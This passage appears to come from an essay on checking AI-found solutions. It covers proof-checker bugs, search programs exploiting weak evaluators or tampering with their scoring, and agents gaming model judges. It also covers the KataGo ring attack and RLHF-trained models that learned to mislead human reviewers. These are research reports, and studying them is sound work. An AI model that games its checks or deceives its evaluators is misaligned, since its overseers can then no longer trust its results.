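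According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July 2026, and the developers published a fix an hour later. In that day's Lean release note, they explain that the bug worked even against comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs that might be dishonest. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both.

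Several other faults came to light that summer. Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though comparator was not vulnerable to it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a few lines of nonsense as a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in how Lean handled text, outside the kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports three more soundness problems, which OpenAI found through AI-driven testing and Lean's developers fixed in a later version.

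These bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary formal proofs. The release notes describe how a malicious program could use them, and a mathematician trying to prove something true is unlikely to trigger one by accident. The risk is greater when a search is rewarded for any proof Lean accepts, since a proof that exploits a bug may be much shorter than a real one. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* lists three defences: using an independent checker, proving the kernel correct in another formal theory, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. The Collatz case shows that one independent checker may not be enough. It also shows that it helps when a claim surprises experts, since they scrutinise a disproof of a famous conjecture far more than a routine lemma.

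### Tests with gaps between them

Evaluators in program search are usually much weaker than a proof assistant. Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's exploits a "cheating phenomenon". Some took advantage of evaluators that relied on cheap, unreliable language models, and others took advantage of evaluators that tested conditions only at separate points.

A wrong candidate can pass such a test. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) is zero at two of these points and positive at the other nine, so it passes. But at 0.15 it equals −0.0025. Testing more points would catch this function, but a search could then find another that dips below zero in one of the narrower gaps.

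A better check is to prove that the function can't fall below zero between test points. If the function's slope is never steeper than L and the test points are a distance h apart, no point is more than h/2 from a test point. A function that is at least Lh/2 at every test point therefore can't fall below zero anywhere. In the example, the slope is at most 1.7 and the gap is 0.1, so the function has to be at least 0.085 at each test point. It is zero at two of them, so the evaluator rejects it. This stricter rule never accepts an invalid function, though it does reject some valid ones.

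Sometimes the test is accurate but leaves out what the mathematician wanted. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes experiments with OpenEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve. The goal was to find bijections, rules that pair each object in one set with exactly one object in another. Mathematicians want rules that explain why the two sets match. One program instead listed all the objects in both sets and paired them by their positions in the lists.

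The researchers prevented this, partly by telling a language model that judged the programs to look for cheating, with examples. But another exploit appeared in a problem about Dyck paths, which are paths on a grid that never cross a diagonal. Each path has two measurements, called area and bounce, and the rule had to turn each path into another with the two values swapped. The program measured a path's area, then searched through other paths until it found one whose bounce was the same number. It scored almost perfectly, but a mathematician would have rejected it at once because searching gives no insight into why the paths match.

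### Programs that interfered with their scoring

Some candidates get a high score by changing the evaluation, as FunSearch's programs did when they altered their inputs or the stored correct answer. Other FunSearch programs returned unusual results that the scoring code handled badly, such as sets of identical vectors. Alex Novikov of the FunSearch team told Dharna and colleagues that this is a particular danger when a language model writes code that the evaluator runs. Unlike a list of numbers, a running program can affect the computer it runs on.

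A certificate protects the final result from this kind of interference. Even if a program had corrupted its own evaluator, anyone could still copy the 512 points into a clean program and check them again. This works because the points of a cap set are the result. Checking is harder when the result is a program, as with FunSearch's packing rules, because researchers have to run it, but they can still do so on new data in an isolated system.

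Rechecking at the end comes too late if the search has already spent most of its time improving an exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a system that tries to catch exploits earlier. After a candidate passes the evaluator, a separate AI agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't use flagged candidates as parents for new ones. The agent can notice things that a numerical score doesn't capture, but a search can also find ways around a learned judge like this one.

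### Using models as judges

ACES, a system for generating varied programming puzzles, shows how easily a judge can go wrong. One language model wrote puzzles and another labelled each one with the programming skills it required, from a list of ten. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. Dharna and colleagues describe a test in which the archive started with only three puzzles. The writing model began adding comments that listed impressive skills above simple, unrelated code. The labelling model copied the skills from the comments, so the archive filled up and looked very diverse. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

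Mikayel Samvelyan described a similar problem in Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, meant to help developers find weaknesses. Another model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found text so unlike the scoring model's training data that the model scored safe answers as unsafe, and the search filled its collection with prompts that didn't work. The team got better results when it used a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

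In *Gaia2* (2026), Froger, Andrews and colleagues measured how much a verifier improves when ordinary code does part of the checking. They tested AI agents on tasks in a simulated phone, such as updating contacts and sending messages. One verifier was a language model that read everything the agent had done, along with the criteria for success. The other used code to check exact details, such as which email the agent had replied to, and used the same language model only to judge free text. On 450 attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures, the language model alone was right about 53% of the attempts it passed, compared with 99% for the combined verifier.

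Even the combined verifier had a weakness, which appeared when the researchers used an early version to train an agent. In tasks that only required sending the user an answer, the agent learned to send messages full of increasingly complex code. The messages gave the user no information, but the language model accepted them. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the messages.

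Froger and colleagues had also tested the verifier by altering correct attempts in ways that should or shouldn't change its verdict, but they note that such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated. The 99% figure came from running agents built on various models, so it is a poor guide to how the verifier would do against an agent trained to get past it.

### How mathematicians noticed loopholes

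In a study of AlphaEvolve that appeared in May 2026, Bäuerle and colleagues examined how experts dealt with these problems in their own research. The 11 participants were faculty and senior researchers in mathematics at universities in the US and Europe. Some rarely wrote code and others were proficient in Python. Each had a 45-minute introduction and could then run experiments on any problem for three months, with a shared channel for asking the developers questions. Bäuerle's team interviewed participants after three or four weeks, and analysed the messages in the channel and the records of all the experiments. Two team members coded the interviews and messages independently, then compared their results.

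To find loopholes, participants looked at the graph of scores, the mathematical objects the programs had produced, and pictures of those objects. They seldom found any by reading code, since a single program could run to more than 1,000 lines. A flat line on the graph suggested that something was broken, and tiny improvements could be chance or rounding error. Some participants knew roughly what answer to expect, which helped them tell whether a run was making progress. Others let a run continue to see whether simpler solutions would appear, or whether a good result had been luck.

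A rising score was often misleading. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Most participants therefore began with short runs, checked the results, changed the evaluator and started again. They moved to runs of several days only once the results looked right. This is a slow way to find out what a score leaves out, but the mathematicians were also working out what they wanted to ask.

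The interface included a critique agent, a language model that read the problem description and scoring code before a run began. The AlphaEvolve team had given it a list of the loopholes they knew about. It was good at spotting these common loopholes, and participants found that it helped them correct their evaluators sooner. New ones still often appeared during the runs. The agent could see only the set-up, so it could not respond to what the search produced later.

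The study does not report how many loopholes the agent caught or missed, and it had no comparison group working without the agent. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and built the interface, acknowledge that there is little evidence for how well such tools work. Participants had no strict limits on computing costs, so they could launch a run, discover that it was exploiting the score, and launch another. Mathematicians who had to pay for each run would get fewer chances to find a loophole this way.

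## Understanding a solution and finding its weaknesses

Once someone has checked that a cap set is valid, it stays valid, because its points don't change. But a circuit, a game program or a medical classifier can pass every test and then fail when the temperature, the opponent or the hospital changes. Tests can show that such a solution works without showing why, and even someone who knows why it works may not know when it will fail.

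People can find out when a solution will fail by understanding how it works or by testing it. An engineer who knows that a circuit's timing depends on its electrical resistance, which changes with temperature, can predict problems in hot weather. Someone who knows nothing about the circuit can find the same problems by heating it with a light bulb.

### A timer without a clock

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 60-watt bulb in this way on a circuit whose workings nobody had designed. The circuit had to distinguish two square-wave tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

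An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied none of these. The circuit had to fit in a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can rewire. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every tenth of a millisecond or every millisecond. The circuit therefore had to judge intervals about 100,000 times longer than its parts take to react, which many people thought was impossible.

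A string of 1,800 bits set every connection and function in the corner of the chip, so there were 2^1800 candidates. A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings. In each generation, it kept the best string and bred 49 more, changing an average of 2.7 bits in each. To score a candidate, the equipment loaded it onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, regardless of which tone produced the higher voltage.

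Thompson had to correct this score because small quirks in the measurement gave some credit to circuits that merely copied their input to their output, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier score, based only on whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, also failed because small improvements didn't raise it.

The search took two to three weeks, at five seconds per candidate. After 220 generations, the best circuit was still basically copying its input. By generation 2,550, it was producing waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the finished circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

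### The cells with no connection

Thompson then tried to find out which parts mattered. Tracing the wiring ruled out about half of the cells and wires because they had no path to the output. A program then picked cells at random and fixed their outputs at constant values, keeping each change only if the score did not drop. Thompson also watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch effects too small for the program to detect. This process left 32 cells.

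Some of these 32 cells also had no connected path to the output, yet holding their values constant made the circuit perform worse. Holding one of them constant made it much worse, although that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. Digital designers ordinarily try to make such effects irrelevant. Like the circuits that worked as radios, this one used physical effects that improved its score.

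The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Next to the bulb, at 43°C, its output for the higher tone sometimes dropped to zero. On a cool evening with the laboratory windows open, at 23.5°C, its output for the lower tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. With no clock, the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

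When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type. Thompson proposed scoring future candidates on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favour circuits that worked on all of them.

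### What later analysis explained

Researchers later probed the circuit more thoroughly and found that it responds to the length of a single pulse. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit's feedback loops settle into fixed states, where they stay until the pulse ends. Within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output has changed to the right value. Somehow the circuit's response depends on how long the pulse lasted, although the researchers detected no activity between the loops settling and the pulse ending. They looked for it by measuring power consumption, routing internal signals to the outside, and building a detector for very short pulses.

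The researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour in a simulation or with a copy made from separate chips. Their best guess was that some unknown capacitance on the original chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. They could explain the later steps, in which the loops oscillate briefly and other cells turn the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells all lie beside or on the path of signals whose delays are critical, so interfering with them probably changes those delays.

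The researchers did not know how the circuit kept time, but their partial explanation helped them judge whether it would keep working over months of use. Tests could not show this, because each trial had lasted five seconds and some circuits behave well for a long time before suddenly changing. In this circuit, every high pulse resets the loops, so a fault is unlikely to build up.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

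Engineers now face a similar problem with parts they hope to sell. Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in devices such as phones and car radars. Shaped pieces of metal between their transistors combine, filter and match the signals. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, explains that designers usually start from a known template and adjust its dimensions.

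Sengupta's group starts from the required behaviour instead. It divides an area into square tiles, each either metal or empty, and an algorithm searches for a pattern that produces that behaviour. Even a grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows about 2^324 patterns. Running a full electromagnetic simulation of each candidate would be slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict the results. A genetic algorithm or similar search can then try many more patterns. The group checks the resulting designs through simulations and measurements of manufactured chips, which don't depend on the network's predictions.

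The group described its general method in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, a summary of an essay by Sengupta, reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

Sengupta told The Engineer that "Humans cannot really understand [the designs], but they can work better." Hashemi, a chip designer at the University of Southern California, has had the same experience with designs from a student's search algorithm, which doesn't use machine learning. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports that Hashemi, after nearly 30 years in the field, could not yet explain why these designs were better than his own.

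These chips are less mysterious than Thompson's circuit in that the simulator includes the physics that makes them work, so an engineer can calculate how a pattern will behave even without understanding it intuitively. But the simulator can be wrong. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which describes a related method for circuit boards, warns that its results are not enough to validate a design for manufacture and calls for physical tests. Sengupta also told Electronics For You that people remain essential because the AI produces flawed arrangements as well as efficient ones.

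The lack of an explanation matters most when a design fails, because an engineer who doesn't know what each piece of metal does has no obvious way to repair the design.

### A language model that repaired the patterns

*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) tested whether a language model could supply the missing explanation. Zhou and Sengupta gave Claude Opus 5.5 the tile patterns as text, with no calculator, simulator or other tools. For each pattern, the model had to write an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary parts such as capacitors and inductors that should behave like the metal. An engineer can check the circuit by simulating it.

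The model identified the signal paths and ground connections correctly in all 22 patterns, although it missed one isolated tile. Its predictions were less accurate. Its average error for eight evolved designs was 0.30, where zero is a perfect match, compared with 0.76 for guessing the same standard value at every frequency. It placed features at frequencies about 16% too low, and correctly estimated the intended frequency of only three of the eight designs. Most of the error came from the circuits it proposed, not from its arithmetic.

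Repairing failed designs was a harder test of the explanations. The researchers took seven designs that failed their specifications and let the model change up to 12 tiles in each, with five simulations for feedback. All seven improved, and five met their specifications. In one design, the model identified a large piece of metal connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to join this piece to the signal path and predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels; in simulation, it fell to 0.46.

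A correct prediction about a change is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description. The model correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall in 21 of 26 cases across all the edits, but its predictions were too optimistic at 80 gigahertz. Its first edits, made before it saw the effect of any change, improved all seven designs. The researchers checked the repairs only in simulation, and they didn't compare the model with a simple search that had the same number of simulations and tile changes, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed to the final repairs.

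### The ring that beat KataGo

A solution can also have a weakness that ordinary use almost never reveals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found one in KataGo by training another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). KataGo is the program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional Go moves.

The researchers kept KataGo fixed and rewarded the attacking program for winning. Unlike in self-play, the opponent never improved, so the attacker could specialise in KataGo's mistakes. It also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when planning moves. The first attacker won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to end the game before KataGo had secured its territory under the scoring rules used in training. The researchers blocked this and trained again.

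The new attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring, and then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo kept playing elsewhere as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, and the attacker won by capturing the many stones in the ring.

Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. But Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned its trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

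An average can easily hide a flaw like this. Suppose a program badly misjudges a position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. Even if it loses all of those games, they make up only 0.01% of its results, which nobody would notice. But an opponent who knows how to create the position can do so repeatedly.

### Defences that did not hold

KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each. The second defence alternated for several rounds between training an attacker and training the defender to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

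| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The defences helped against some of the known attacks. The new attackers mostly won with other versions of the ring, which suggests that the defending programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not to judge rings in general. Yudkowsky's argument about nearest unblocked strategies predicts this pattern. Go has exact rules for deciding who has won, but a program can still play some positions badly.

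The third defence, which used a vision transformer, also tested whether the weakness came only from the way KataGo's usual network combines information from nearby points. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so at least part of the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in self-play, which rarely produces such rings. By 2024, researchers could teach a person when KataGo would fail, but they had neither a full explanation nor a lasting fix.

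### An X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals

A weakness can do harm even without an opponent to exploit it. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. The tank story illustrates this but did not happen. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a real case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*.

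Researchers trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American sources, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the National Institutes of Health images. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from. One clue to the source was the small metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right.

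The researchers measured how often the network rated a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from a third source, Indiana University. Ranking the first set of images only by the hospital each came from would have scored 0.861.

Those figures alone don't prove that the network used the shortcut, since images from a new hospital may be harder. But the researchers found that a network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. When they artificially increased the difference in pneumonia rates, the score rose on images from the original hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The network had still learned something about pneumonia, because 0.815 is well above chance, but its score at the original hospitals overstated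 how well it could do the task.

### Chess ideas without words

People learned the ring attack by watching games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract useful ideas from a superhuman program more deliberately. They worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess through self-play, and looked for ideas as follows:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play and rejected another.
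2. They recorded the activity inside its neural network along both lines, and looked for a direction in that activity, a weighted sum of a few of the network's internal values, that was consistently higher along the preferred lines. They treated each such direction as a possible concept.
3. They kept concepts that were easier to build from the network's activity in AlphaZero's games than from its activity in human games, as a sign that people might not know them.
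4. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept. If it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind, they counted the concept as teachable.

The fourth step matters because a direction in a network may mean nothing useful. If another player can learn from examples of the direction, it probably captures something about how to play.

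Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first attempted some unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those positions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first, though some improved much more than others.

This is encouraging, but four players and a small number of puzzles can't show how large the effect is. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the gain. The grandmasters also learned from moves rather than a stated rule, so a player can learn to recognise when AlphaZero would give up material for a long-term advantage and still be unable to say when that would be a mistake. Because AlphaZero supplied the answers, the puzzles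 could not have revealed a weakness like KataGo's.

### Whether oversight needs an explanation

These cases are relevant to the debate over whether people should rely on systems they don't understand. That debate has mostly been about medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong decision can do serious harm.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that careful tests matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a full account of its mechanism. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing. London would require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task, under the conditions in which people will use it.

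In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can read from the start, rather than trust explanations added to opaque models afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One readable model predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using a few rules about age, sex and past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

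Later papers came somewhat closer to London's position. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) agrees with Rudin that added explanations can mislead, but recommends thorough validation as the better safeguard. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a classifier without showing whether the classifier responded to a sign of disease or to something else in the same place. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a good record and proper testing can justify trust in an opaque system's results, but that this trust doesn't settle what a doctor should do for a particular patient.

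The pneumonia classifier supports London's argument, provided that developers follow what London says about conditions of use. A test at a third hospital exposed the problem, and running it didn't require understanding the network. The case also illustrates Rudin's concern, because a developer who tested only at the first two hospitals would have had an excellent score and no warning. With a readable model, developers might have seen that it relied on which hospital an image came from before anyone used it elsewhere. But this approach is difficult with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as age and past offences.

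Millions of ordinary games would not have revealed KataGo's weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones, so its accuracy in typical games did not protect it. London can reply that a system that will face opponents should be tested by opponents, which is how the researchers found the flaw. They found it without first explaining the network, which counts against any claim that people must understand a system to discover its weaknesses. Fixing the flaw might still require a better explanation, since training on examples has not been enough.

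Making a circuit's design readable may also reduce its performance. Thompson points out that engineers understand a circuit by dividing it into parts and limiting how the parts interact. The evolved circuit had no such limits and probably used far less silicon than a conventional design would, though Thompson admits that a brilliant designer could prove this wrong. Rudin's claim that readable models are often just as accurate comes from prediction problems and may not apply to a search for new hardware. The Princeton group may be able to measure any loss of performance directly. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites the group's recent work on amplifiers whose style designers can control, from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive".

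Tests are enough when people can reproduce the conditions that matter, such as temperatures, supply voltages and X-rays from other hospitals. Explanations matter more when people can't, for example when a circuit has to run for ten years and engineers have a month to test it. Even then, the explanation doesn't have to be complete. The researchers who studied Thompson's circuit never found its timer, but knowing that every pulse reset the loops gave them a reason to expect the circuit to keep working.

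## What human reviewers can judge

When nobody can check a solution exactly or test it under every condition that matters, a human reviewer has to decide whether to accept it. The reviewer can err by rejecting a discovery or by approving an exploit. Automated checks do some of this work, but a person still has to judge whatever they don't cover.

### Rejecting a discovery, approving an exploit

Some Go players took Move 37 for an operator's mistake. Diplomacy players similarly misjudged Diplodocus's fleet-based German opening. France often had a chance to attack, but Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that most French players held back because they thought a Germany built on fleets was no threat. The strategy worked extremely well. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back and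 finished in a very strong position. An expert reviewing that retreat move by move would probably have called it a blunder.

An experiment with a robot hand illustrates the second error. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to train an AI system from human judgements instead of a hand-written score. From time to time, a person compared two video clips of the system's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal, and the system inferred a reward from these choices. In one task, the hand had to grasp an object. The person saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

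Reviewers can also correctly reject solutions that no score would have rejected. Marc Schoenauer's underground rock layouts, described earlier, scored very well on a standard geological criterion based on how waves align. An expert dismissed the layouts, which Lehman and colleagues describe as chaotic, unnatural piles of many-sided rocks. The score measured how well a layout explained the echoes but did not include what the expert knew about how rock lies in the ground.

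The Go players and the rock expert both objected to something unfamiliar, but only the rock expert was right. One likely reason is that the rock expert's objection was about the goal. The search was supposed to find the real layout of the rock, and real rock does not look like the layout it produced. The Go players' objection was about the means. They knew which moves had usually led to wins, but AlphaGo only had to win, and it could do so with a move they had learned to avoid. Experts' objections are probably more reliable when they are about what a solution has to be than about how to reach it.

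### How often an approval is right

Even a careful reviewer can approve more exploits than discoveries if exploits are much more common. In an invented example, a search returns 1,000 surprising candidates, of which 100 are discoveries and 900 are exploits. The reviewer approves 80% of the discoveries and 10% of the exploits, which is 80 discoveries and 90 exploits. Only 47% of the approved candidates are discoveries.

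The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Discoveries approved | Exploits approved | Share of approvals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| The reviewer passes every discovery | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| The reviewer passes 20% of exploits | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| The reviewer passes 5% of exploits | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| The reviewer passes 1% of exploits | 80 | 9 | 90% |
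| 300 of the 1,000 are discoveries | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 10 of the 1,000 are discoveries | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The search returns one discovery for every nine exploits, and the reviewer is eight times as likely to pass a discovery as an exploit, so the approvals contain eight discoveries for every nine exploits. For half of the approvals to be discoveries, the reviewer would have to be nine times as likely to pass a discovery as an exploit. Passing fewer exploits can improve the ratio much more than passing more discoveries can, because the reviewer already passes 80% of discoveries.

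The reviewer's rejections look much more accurate than the approvals. Only 20 of the 830 rejected candidates are discoveries, so 98% of the rejections are correct. But those 20 are a fifth of all the discoveries, and nobody will know they were missed unless someone rechecks the rejected candidates.

A second reviewer with the same error rates would help if the two made their mistakes independently. If both had to approve a candidate, 64 discoveries and nine exploits would pass, so 88% of the approved candidates would be real discoveries. However, the reviewers would reject 36 discoveries instead of 20. The gain would be much smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same exploits. For example, a second person watching the robot hand through the same camera would have seen the same convincing grasp.

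### Training a system to win approval

The example treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed, but they can get worse once approval becomes the objective, because the search then selects for solutions that look right to the reviewer, whether or not they are right. Suppose the search creates its next 1,000 candidates by making small changes to the 170 that the reviewer approved. More than half of those 170 are exploits the reviewer missed, and the reviewer will also miss many of the exploits derived from them. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but more of the exploits are now of the kind they tend to miss.

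Language model developers face this problem because they often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the objective is the score from a reward model, the stand-in for human judgement described earlier.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check a model's answers. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per reading answer and ten per program, and they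 could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. One imitated careful judgements of the same kind of answer, and the other imitated the general preferences of users on ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators relied on two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

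| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers barely improved in accuracy. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If the reviewer in the invented example passed exploits at the rates for programming, 23% of approvals would be sound before the training and 16% after it.

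Carelessness can't explain why the evaluators did worse after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the programs written after RLHF. Most individual evaluators got worse. When the researchers rewarded models for exact correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

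The trained models made mistakes that were harder to spot. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. Their incorrect programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions. Evaluators therefore had to rely on their own tests, which many of these programs passed. One passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program it replaced passed 58.3% of the full set, but such programs usually failed the evaluator's first test.

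These results come from models with about seven billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's systems. The evaluators also worked quickly, alone and without AI help. But none of the models had trained on the verdicts of the people who later judged them, so they must have exploited weaknesses that many reviewers share.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

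One response is to give reviewers an AI assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on the narrow task of judging whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. The final verdict was the most common one, and the assistant's confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed.

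The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences for which confidence was 62% or lower. They gave different groups of people different parts of the assistant's output and compared them with a group that had no help, which was right 69.3% of the time. Only one of the nine forms of help produced a significant improvement, to 73.3%, and it showed people the search results and selected quotations but not the assistant's reasoning or verdict.

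When the assistant was right, people did best if they saw both its verdict and its reasoning, scoring 86% compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence figure also led people into mistakes, but showing the verdict alone did no measurable harm. People who saw only the evidence improved to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did no worse than people without help when it was wrong.

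Participants had received several warnings that the assistant's summary and evidence could mislead them and that any verdict it gave could be wrong. The warnings were not enough, as those who saw the verdict with its reasoning still relied on it too much. Because every group received the warnings, the study can't show whether they helped at all.

The benefit of showing evidence is less certain than the harm from showing too much. The benefit was four percentage points, and testing nine forms of help raised the chance that one would appear to work by luck. It also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, accuracy without help on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help.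 An assistant that makes beginners more accurate may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

### Debates and panels

Reviewers might also do better if they heard both sides. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Ideally, each system exposes the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would have missed.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic. In the debate condition, participants then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for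 instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single copy of Claude argued for one of the statements, true or false, and answered questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. An AI system that explains and defends its own solution is more like this single adviser than a debate.

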